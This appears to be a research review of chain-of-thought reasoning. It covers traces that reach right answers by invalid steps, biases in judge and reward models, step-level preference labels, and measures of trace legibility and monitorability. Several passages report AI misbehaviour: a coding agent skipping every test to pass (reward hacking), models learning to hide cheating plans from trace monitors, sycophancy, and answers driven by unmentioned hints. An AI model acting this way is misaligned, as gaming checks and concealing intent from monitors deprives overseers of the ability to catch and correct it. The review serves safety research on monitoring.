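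Stronger models also produced unsound traces. On 32 problems, the derivation was unsound in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both 2025 models. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems, because Mang and colleagues had picked ones that the small model only ever got right by unsound reasoning.

People had to judge these traces by hand. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems for which a program can check that each step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right. A typical problem states how many animals live in each habitat and how many organs each animal has, then asks for a total. The 124-million-parameter model learned only from valid traces with no unnecessary steps, on problems that needed up to 15 operations.

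| Operations needed | Accuracy | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces that fail only when compared with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The last column counts traces that look correct on their own, with no errors in notation or arithmetic, but use a quantity that the problem does not call for. In one example, the model computes a total as 15 when it should be 6. The question asks for nine times the difference between that total and a number 5 greater, so the wrong total cancels out and the answer is still right.

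The 31.6% probably overstates how often right answers come with invalid traces in ordinary mathematics. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so two quantities often have the same value by chance, and a multiplication by zero can erase an earlier mistake. These coincidences explain 353 of the 377 cases at 23 operations in which a step used the wrong inputs. Nearly half of the invalid traces also failed on form, mostly because the program could not parse them. The upward trend is more informative than the exact rate. Training the model for twice as long raised the share of right answers with valid traces at 23 operations only from 68% to 71%.

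The counts for the hardest problems allow an estimate of how well answer labels would work in preference pairs. Of the right answers, 68% had valid traces, compared with 6% of the wrong ones. If a developer paired right answers with wrong ones at random, the chosen trace would be valid and the rejected one invalid in about 64% of pairs. In another 30%, both traces would be invalid, and the chosen one would have reached the right answer despite its errors. Only 2% of pairs would favour an invalid trace over a valid one. Answer labels would therefore usually favour sound reasoning, but almost a third of the chosen traces would be invalid. Real pairs contain two attempts at the same problem, so the exact shares would differ.

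A trace can also help a model without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues trained another copy of the model on traces in which the tokens of roughly the first 30% of sentences were shuffled. None of the traces it wrote passed the checker, yet it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a copy trained to answer without a trace. The scrambled text still contained intermediate values that the model could use in later steps. These models learned by imitation alone, so the study does not show how DPO or reinforcement learning would change the rates.

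### Answers that do not depend on the trace

Yu and colleagues ask a different question: does the model use its trace to reach the answer, and could a reader do the same? Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer when software cuts the trace off after $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability with the whole trace. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

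$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If the model gives its answer the same probability at the start as at the end, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last few tokens and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the jump comes halfway and the model spends the rest of the trace confirming its answer, CIR is half as high.

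The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses another language model as a verifier. Software deletes the final answer from the trace, and the verifier tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR fell on 17. On 18, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the trace short barely affected the answer. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a copy trained to answer without a trace did about as well as the one that used traces. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the copy with traces was 18 percentage points more accurate. In an extreme case, a Llama model's entire trace for a number puzzle was "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the prompt.

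On tasks like these, the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote in the trace, so a label based on the answer is weak evidence of whether the trace is sound. Pairs built from such labels would mostly teach accidental differences between the two texts.

Both measures did improve on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. They also improved on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. When a problem is too hard to solve without a trace, rewarding the answer seems to encourage the model to use one.

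Yu and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to fine-tune the model on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before RLVR. They tested it on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero. Without the traces, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. With 512 traces, CIR reached about 0.4, SR about 0.75 and accuracy roughly 60%. Even 64 traces were enough for most of the gain in CIR and SR.

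The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR just by repeating the question in its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after deleting any paraphrase of the question. SR still rose.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. The triangle trace comes from the MATH run in which both measures improved, and a verifier could easily get 4.5 from its base and height. The remedies make a model more likely to rely on what it writes and to write enough for a reader to follow, but they don't stop it from writing something false. A reward for CIR could also discourage a model from checking its work after the first complete answer, because the tokens in those checks lower the score.

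### When a judge model chooses the trace

A checker that looks only at the answer accepts an unsound trace if its answer is right. A judge model can read the whole trace and, ideally, reject it. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark in mathematics and engineering, tests this with a set of flawed derivations that reach right answers.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognitive Pairwise Training (CPT), in which a model reads a problem, the correct answer and two traces, then learns to write a short analysis and say whether one trace is better or both are equally good or bad. The labels came from a 235-billion-parameter model that judged each pair eight times, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least five judgements agreed. They also included almost 13,000 pairs in which a small model was right and a larger one wrong, to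 keep the trained model from learning that the larger model's trace or the longer trace is always better.

CPT uses imitation, not DPO, to train the model to judge traces. After further training in mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter model prepared with CPT averaged 69.4% on seven tests, compared with 67.3% for one prepared with DPO. The CPT model was also better at declining unanswerable questions, with an F1 score of 66.4 against 63.6. The DPO pairs used answer correctness as the label, so the two models differed in both label and training method, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

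To compare the reasoning itself, Li and colleagues paired traces from the CPT model with traces from a model that had skipped CPT. In each pair, either both answers were right or both were wrong. The judge favoured whichever trace came second, so they averaged the results over both orders. Among the 247 pairs with a clear winner, the CPT trace won 55.9%. It won 49.9% when both answers were right and 64.6% when both were wrong.

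The effect of length depended on whether the answers were right. When both were right, the judge preferred the CPT trace 82.7% of the time if it was much shorter and 20.0% if it was much longer. When both were wrong, the judge preferred it 96.2% of the time if it was much longer. Li and colleagues conclude that the judge has no simple preference for length. They explain, from reading the traces, that the shorter trace was often more direct when both answers were right, but often ended in "I don't know" or a forced one-line answer when both were wrong.

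That rules out a judge that always prefers the longer trace, but the judge saw the correct answer, so it could have favoured brevity in successful traces and visible effort in failed ones without assessing the steps. Li and colleagues do not report how many pairs fell into each length group, and only 103 pairs with two wrong answers had a clear winner. The same judge had labelled the CPT training data, so the trained model may have learned the judge's preferences. Used as DPO labels, such judgements would teach a model to keep trying when stuck, but they could also teach it to bluff when the honest answer is "I don't know".

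Li and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of three human experts on 100 pairs. Where a majority of the experts agreed, the judge matched them on 65.3% of pairs. When both traces were right, it sometimes chose between them based on a cosmetic difference. When both were wrong, it tended to prefer the one whose final number was closer to the right answer, even if its argument was worse.

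### What judges and reward models prefer

Tests that change one feature at a time show these preferences more clearly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite chat answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more heavily formatted or more full of jargon. They then compared reward models' and judge models' choices with people's.

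Reward models preferred the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also liked structure, so the models' preference for it was mostly harmless. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The five features together had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

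Part of the bias came from the training data. People had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the exaggerated version was rejected, then retrained the reward models. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained.

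Developers can also overcorrect for length. When Fein and colleagues had a model stretch correct answers to mathematics questions to an average of 477 words, an older reward model favoured the long versions, while some newer ones penalised them. Penalising length is no better a test of soundness than rewarding it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or shifted it to another feature. To find out, developers have to train a model or select responses with the corrected reward, then measure several features of the result.

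These tests used ordinary answers. The closest evidence on text that imitates reasoning comes from Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*. They gave 17 models two options and inserted phrases such as "wait wait" or "Let me think" between them. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% in the worst cases on preference data, and usually by 2 to 9% on factual questions. The wrong option always came second, so the phrases may have drawn attention to whatever followed them. The phrases were not part of either option, so the result does not show that judges prefer traces containing "wait".

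Wang and colleagues then added false arguments after both options and varied which option was correct. A bare claim that most experts favoured the wrong option misled the models more than a longer argument full of second thoughts. Overall, reasoning models were more easily swayed by the inserted phrases than ordinary models of similar size. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports the opposite for other biases, finding that a judge became less sensitive to length, order and majority opinion when it reasoned before deciding. That study compared a model with and without its thinking mode, while Wang and colleagues compared separately trained models, so differences in training could explain the disagreement.

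### Shortcuts in the task and shortcuts in the grading

Reward hacking means earning a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) documents a case from the training of a coding agent. The agent had to complete a partly finished program so that all the tests passed. In one attempt, it changed the test settings to skip every test, and it stated this plan openly in its trace. During the same training run, two such tricks spread to nearly all the agent's training environments before OpenAI fixed the flaws that allowed them.

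An agent that skips the tests takes a shortcut in the task because it gets the required result without doing the work, and it can be completely open about this in its trace. A model that recalls a memorised answer and writes an empty derivation also takes a shortcut in the task.

A model can take a different kind of shortcut when a judge grades the trace itself. The judge tends to prefer traces that look careful, so the model may write "let me verify this" without verifying anything, or arrange a weak argument under tidy headings, which raises the grade even if it doesn't improve the answer.

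Comparing whole traces can encourage shortcuts in the task or traces that merely look good, depending on the labels. If the label comes from an answer checker, training favours any route to an accepted answer, including shortcuts, but gives the model no direct incentive to make the trace look good. If a judge reads the traces, training can also favour whatever impresses that judge, and it discourages shortcuts only to the extent that the judge notices them. Scoring traces for signs of misbehaviour may also teach a model to hide its plans.

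With a fixed set of pairs, DPO can amplify only the tricks that already appear in them. If developers collect new pairs from the trained model after each round, as Pang and colleagues did, a trick that appeared in preferred traces in one round becomes more common in the next and has more chances to be preferred again.

### Labels on single steps

Developers can label the step where the reasoning goes wrong instead of the whole trace. According to Puduppully and colleagues, Jonathan Uesato and others found in 2022 that models trained on step labels and models trained on final-answer labels had similar accuracy on word problems, but those trained on final-answer labels reached more of their right answers through wrong steps.

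Step-DPO, which Xin Lai and others proposed in 2024, builds preference pairs from individual reasoning steps. It finds the first wrong step in a failed solution, keeps the correct steps before it, and pairs the wrong step with a correct alternative. The loss is the same as in ordinary DPO, except that it compares the two steps instead of whole responses and treats the shared beginning as part of the prompt.

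When a preference label compares single steps instead of whole traces, it covers perhaps 50 tokens instead of 10,000, so far less accidental wording affects the update. Length also matters less, because two steps might differ by 20 tokens, while whole traces can differ by thousands.

Newer methods often judge the steps as well as check the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) does this in reinforcement learning. Its auditing instructions tell a judge to mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even when the final answer is right, and to identify the first such step.

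Mang and colleagues argue that general-purpose step graders miss subtle fallacies, so they wrote a separate grading guide for each problem and had a model score the whole trace against it. They measured the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem would be both right and sound. Compared with rewarding answers alone, their method raised this from 26.7% to 62.6% and reduced Miracle Steps, which are unjustified jumps to a correct answer, by 71%. The figure was still 21.3 points higher when attempts only had to reach the right answer, so the model could solve a good share of the problems only by unsound reasoning.

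Long traces make step labels unreliable. The correct AIME answers in *ChainPrune* averaged 253 steps before training. If a judge wrongly rejects just 1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one step in about 92% of sound traces of that length. Step-DPO would then use a sound step as the rejected one.

Some errors also can't be found by checking a step on its own. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the invalid traces that reached right answers had correct notation and arithmetic throughout. To find their errors, a judge would have to work out which quantities the problem required at each point, which is much of the work of solving it.

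Reasoning models also make mistakes and then correct them. Step-DPO stops at the first wrong step, so its pairs never include a correction. A developer could label corrections as good steps, but a model might then learn to make easy mistakes in order to correct them. Labelling steps also does not ensure that the model's answer depends on them. Every step in a trace can be valid even if the answer was determined before the model wrote the first one.

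## Whether a readable trace is an informative one

Anyone who monitors a model needs traces that they can follow and that reveal what the model is doing. Researchers measure three qualities of a trace. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow it. Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. Monitorability is how well a monitor that reads it can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. Training could improve one of these and damage another, for example by making traces tidier while removing the sentence that reveals a shortcut.

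### Rating how a trace reads

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a prompt that has a judge model score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. The judge has to assume that the reader is the person who asked the question and has no outside help. Most of the prompt's rated examples are for finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4.

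| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Works through the arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Gives only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Solves the problem, then adds an invented law that gives 2.92, but still answers 5 | 4 | 4 |

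Neither score measures whether the reasoning is sound. In the 16/64 example, Trace B is easy to read and following its steps leads to 1/4, so it could score well on both even though its cancellation is invalid.

Emmons and colleagues rate only correct answers to hard problems. The model may not need its trace on an easy problem, and rating confused traces that end in wrong answers would make the score partly reflect the model's ability. But this method ignores wrong answers, including those caused by a misleading hint.

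To check the judge, the researchers first wrote variants of one trace about balancing a chemical reaction and decided what each should score. They used these cases to improve the prompt, so the judge's agreement with those scores is not independent evidence of its accuracy. They then damaged real traces automatically. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility scores to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage, while the remaining text often stayed legible. The judge can therefore detect severe damage, but the small shifts in wording that preference training might cause are harder to detect.

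The table gives average scores for models from 2025, as percentages of the maximum, on tests such as GPQA and AIME.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No trace scored below 2 for legibility. The judge took points off for repetitive or circular text, and it lowered Qwen3's coverage score where the model seemed to guess a crucial step and hide the guess. Because the scores are so close to the maximum, the method is more useful for detecting sudden deterioration than for ranking models. A capable judge may also inadvertently fill in missing steps, which would make coverage look better than it is for a less expert reader.

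### Testing what a monitor can detect

Monitorability is harder to measure, because researchers have to know how the model behaved before they can test whether a monitor detects it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations from the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Melody Guan and others. They are of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** researchers change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer.
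- **Process:** experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and a monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** researchers measure something about the output directly, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and a monitor has to predict it from the trace.

The score is called g-mean². In its simplest form, which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) use in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, it is

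$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of responses having the property that are flagged by the monitor. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of responses lacking the property that are not flagged. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor with rates of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags each response with a probability of one half scores 0.25 on average.

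Intervention tests need to adjust for answers the model would have given without the intervention. Suppose a model picks option D 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with a hint that favours D. About a quarter of the D answers given with the hint would probably have occurred anyway, so the score should not penalise a monitor for leaving that share unflagged.

OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final answer. Most frontier models were fairly monitorable. The main exception was very low monitorability on Scruples, a set of everyday moral disputes that tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

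Developers still use these tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies them to a new model, with 30 responses to each version of a prompt. It uses one batch of responses to find prompts where the intervention works and another to score the monitor, because reusing the first batch would favour effects exaggerated by chance.

### High on one measure and low on another

A trace can be easy to read without showing why the model chose its answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, added a sentence to a medical question stating that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine, which was the wrong option. A model trained to write short traces chose cyproheptadine and made a clinical case for it without mentioning the added sentence. A monitor cannot tell from that readable argument where the answer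 came from. Emmons and colleagues' method would not rate this trace, because the answer is wrong.

Legibility also depends on the reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models correct traces cut off at many points and recorded how often they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 reasoning models that wrote the traces but ranked 11th on this measure. Emmons and colleagues' judge had given the same model almost full marks for legibility. Its traces may leave out steps that a strong judge can easily fill in but a weak reader cannot.

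This matters for monitoring because developers may have to rely on monitors that are weaker than the model. Small models judged whether complete mathematics traces were correct. When they flagged a trace as incorrect, they were right more often if it came from a higher-ranked reasoning model. The rank correlation was 0.90 for traces with planted errors and 0.84 after adjusting for length. On graduate-level science questions, no relationship remained after adjusting for length, perhaps because the monitors didn't know the relevant facts.

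Roytburg and colleagues also scored traces with three reward models, on problems that all 12 reasoning models had answered correctly. The correlation between a trace's reward and its usefulness to a weaker reader was close to zero. If developers used such reward models to rank traces for preference pairs, the labels would be almost unrelated to how useful the traces were.

### Text that no reader can follow

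*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Jose, which found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise valid traces. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, so the models seem to have used text that people could not read. A simpler explanation is that any cut disrupts a model, because the remaining trace is no longer text it would have written. Researchers can test this by removing readable passages of the same length.

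Jose's finding is compatible with the high legibility scores from Google DeepMind, because traces that average 99% can still contain occasional nonsense, and because Emmons and colleagues excluded traces that led to wrong answers.

Sullivan and Koller offer a reason for such passages. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the trace close to ordinary language, whereas SFT ties the trace to the wording of the training examples. They trained three small base models on school word problems with each method, then asked other models to guess the final answer from part of a trace, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, the answer was harder to guess from traces produced after RLVR than after SFT. The Qwen model showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that traces drift from ordinary language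 when a model has to learn something new.

One theorem shows that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. Drift here includes changes in the answers as well as in the traces, and the theorem holds even if only the answers change. It therefore does not show that a more capable model must write less readable traces.

DPO should favour readable text if the chosen traces are consistently easier to read than the rejected ones. If both traces in each pair are equally odd, the comparison doesn't favour ordinary language, and only the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the wording close to that model's.

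### Readable steps that change nothing

Even when every sentence is clear, a reader may not be able to tell which ones affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by its advantage,

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability after step $a$ is added. Each estimate comes from having the model continue 50 times from that point in the trace. A step counts as consequential if it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points, with allowance for sampling error.

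Two steps in one geometry trace look equally important on the page. Both begin with "Alternatively" and suggest that there may be a mistake. One concerns the problem's set-up and left the probability unchanged. The other concerns the coordinates of a single point, where the model had a sign wrong, and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps are rare, making up about 2% of the steps written by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off. Du and colleagues asked judge models to find them from the text. The best judge did better than chance but scored only a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. In traces with wrong answers, 55 to 60% of these steps were consequential, which is near the limit set by noise. In traces with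 right answers, only 8 to 16% were, against a limit of 72%.

Part of the difference may arise because traces with wrong answers often have a consequential step at the very end, where the model states its answer, and that step is easy to spot. The low figure for right answers is more worrying for preference training, since the chosen trace usually has a right answer. A judge that rewards what looks like the crucial insight may be rewarding a step that had no effect.

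A step with zero advantage can still be a necessary part of the argument. If a model always evaluates part of a logical expression correctly, for example, writing that part down doesn't change the model's chance of success. A judge could therefore be good at assessing whether a step is valid but poor at finding steps with a high advantage.

Du and colleagues also ran 100 of the Scruples disputes with the thinking mode on. Without a hint, 58% of traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, because the hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote anything. If larger models behave the same way, this could help explain why OpenAI's monitors did so badly on Scruples.

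### What reinforcement learning changes

OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. Xiong and colleagues tested whether this early rise, which they call a "free gift", occurs with any training data. They trained two small reasoning models with RLVR on mathematics, code, science or instruction-following tasks, and on mixtures of these. The table gives the highest average g-mean² that each model reached.

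| Training data | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | R1-distilled, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All four kinds | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| All except instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All except instruction following, then instruction following alone | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following data to the mixture helped both models, though the last row partly reflects longer training (1,200 steps, versus 800 for the others). On the smaller model, training on instruction following alone did worse than training on the mixture without it, so variety seems to matter too. Training on science made the Qwen3 model markedly less monitorable on code.

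Greater ability did not reliably make the models easier to monitor. For the R1-distilled model, monitorability rose with performance in mathematics but often fell as performance improved in other fields. For the Qwen3 model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in code. A developer who sees accuracy rise after preference training therefore can't assume that the traces have become more informative.

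Most monitorability tests work by changing the prompt, so a model might score well simply because it repeats hints, even if its answer does not depend on its reasoning. As monitorability rose, the model's internal attention to the prompt increased in both the trace and the answer, while the answer's attention to the trace fell. To check whether answers depended on the reasoning, Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion at the end of a trace and measured whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3, this measure and monitorability mostly rose together, but for the smaller model they often diverged outside mathematics.

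### Long traces and their readers

The best length for a trace depends on who reads it. For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine people who knew reasoning models well and gave them a trace containing errors. Several found it too long, repetitive and badly organised. Four couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself, branched off or revised earlier steps. The survey was small and covered one trace, but it raises a problem for the view that more reflective traces are better, because a self-correction that helps the model can make the argument harder for a person to follow.

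The amount of text is also a burden. Chen and colleagues had people label errors in 13 traces, which contained 2,030 sentences, 1,171 of them with a checkable claim. Their automatic detector found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, so people still had to read many sound ones. Sixteen other participants rated a visual version of the tool highly, but they did not do the same tasks with plain text for comparison. One of them noticed that the model first gave a baseball statistic with phrases like "I'm not sure" and later treated it as fact. A reader who skims a long trace could easily miss the original doubt.

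Longer traces often help when the reader is a program, which doesn't tire. OpenAI found that its models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, models with longer traces tended to be more useful to weaker readers, with a correlation of 0.68. But in both cases the extra text could contain more reasoning, so neither result shows that padding would help. Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest traces of the 12 models in Roytburg and colleagues' study, averaging 686 tokens, and still ranked four places above GPT-OSS-120B. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that DiffusionGemma wrote less than the corresponding Gemma model on every monitorability test and was about as monitorable.

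Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested compression by training two Qwen3 models and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think with three reinforcement learning methods that shorten traces, including L1. On a sycophancy test, no trained model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, even where traces became up to 70% shorter. The short traces still included a mention of the user's political views, which takes only a sentence.

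The results differed on the medical questions with misleading suggestions. Most of the shortened models lost 0.1 or less, but with L1 at its smallest budget, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Sometimes the trace no longer mentioned the suggestion. The share of traces that mentioned it only as agreeing with a conclusion supposedly reached on clinical grounds rose from 11% to 37%.

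The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length, so a fixed minimum length would be a poor safeguard. Olmo 3 under the smallest budget wrote longer traces than one of the shortened Qwen3 models, but it scored 0.49 while the Qwen3 model scored 0.83.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured whether a trace helps another model predict answers to related questions. If $a_{\text{no}}$ is the predictor's accuracy without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ its accuracy with it, the gain is

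$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that was achieved, so going from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third. Shortening the traces significantly reduced this gain in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models became less consistent. On questions about diabetes risk, Olmo 3 originally based almost every answer on the patient's glucose level and named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After training with L1, it still treated high glucose as the main risk in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The traces were still readable, but they had become a poor basis for predicting the model's behaviour.

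Xiong and colleagues got better results with a shorter response limit during training. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered average g-mean² from 0.36 to 0.29, though this result comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model. It is compatible with OpenAI's finding, which concerns how long a model reasons after training. A higher limit during training may produce diffuse traces, while a trained model that reasons longer may put more of its reasoning into the text.

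None of these training experiments used preference pairs. Hong and colleagues' preference training cut traces by about half, less than the compression that did the most damage on the medical questions, so it might do little harm to monitoring. But their labels rewarded only brevity. When two traces are both correct, one may be shorter because it leaves out where the answer came from, and DPO would reward that omission. Developers could check for this by running intervention tests before and after training, and by comparing how often the chosen and rejected traces mention a planted hint.

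Developers may also be able to keep traces short and ask for more text when they need it. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, while the original trace was still in context. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the follow-up answers without the new traces that came with them.

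## What scoring traces does to their use for monitoring

If traces become hard to read, or stop mentioning what influenced an answer, a developer could try to fix this by scoring the traces in training. Some researchers would never score traces in training, because a model may learn to write what the scorer likes without changing what it does. Others accept mild shaping, such as selecting for readable language, and expect it to make traces more useful.

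### The case for leaving traces alone

Developers train answers to look helpful and harmless, which discourages a model from stating a bad plan in its answer, but not necessarily in its trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that reinforcement learning on final results treats a trace much like the model's internal activations. The trace affects the reward only through the result it leads to, so the model is not penalized for writing "let's hack" in it.

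Once a score depends on the trace, a model can lose reward by stating a plan to cheat. Training can then teach it to drop the plan or to follow the plan without writing it down. If cheating still earns a higher reward, training favors hiding the plan. OpenAI found in 2025 that models under enough pressure of this kind learn to write traces that hide their intentions and continue to cheat, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

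How much a model can leave out of its reasoning trace depends on whether it needs the trace to do the task. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model can't complete without writing down its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to do so. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggests that training against traces mostly weakens the tendency to write down reasoning when the task doesn't require it. If so, a monitor might still catch an attack that takes long planning but miss a harmful act that takes almost none. It might miss the attack too, because the steps that the model has to write down may look harmless on their own.

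### The case for mild shaping

Traces can drift away from readable language when training rewards only the answer. Sullivan and Koller argued that nothing then holds the trace to ordinary language, and Korbak and colleagues list this drift among the main threats to monitoring. Rewarding readable language would work against the drift, and a readable trace doesn't have to leave anything out, since a plan to cheat can be written in clear English.

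The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable in its tests of unreleased frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. If traces are becoming less useful for monitoring anyway, a rule against scoring them protects less than it seems to.

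Shaping could also train a model's reasons directly, where the model relies on its trace to reach the answer. Training on answers can't do this, because a good answer may come from good reasons or from a wish to pass inspection, and a score for the answer treats both alike. Korbak and colleagues think that supervising the reasoning might make models reason more safely, and that a large improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. People who favour shaping usually want to limit it to early training, when the model is less able to game the score, and to selecting among traces the model wrote itself instead of rewriting them.

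In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others at OpenAI described prover-verifier training, in which a large model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and a small model learned to predict whether they were correct. The large model was rewarded in one role for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and in the other for wrong solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people working under a time limit got better at checking the solutions meant to be correct, whereas training for right answers alone made solutions harder to check. But the same people got worse at checking the deliberately wrong solutions, so training can also make false arguments more convincing. The method also relied on known answers, which aren't available for judging what a model intends.

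A newer proposal rewards traces for how much they reveal about the model's own output. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use mutual information, which for a prompt $x$, trace $r$ and output $y$ is

$$I(r;y\mid x)=H(y\mid x)-H(y\mid x,r).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model agrees to a harmful request half the time, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about the output. A trace that always makes the decision clear removes the whole bit, while a trace that reads the same whether the model agrees or refuses removes none. The method uses neither labels nor a monitor, so it gives the model no direct reward for pleasing a monitor.

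Bakker and Anwar tried rewarding mutual information between traces and outputs in three models whose traces had become less informative through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage, monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses, and answers came to depend more on the traces. These results are the best evidence for shaping traces, but researchers had degraded the three models on purpose, and unintended faults may respond differently. Mutual information also doesn't require plain language, because a private code word for each output would score as well as an explanation.

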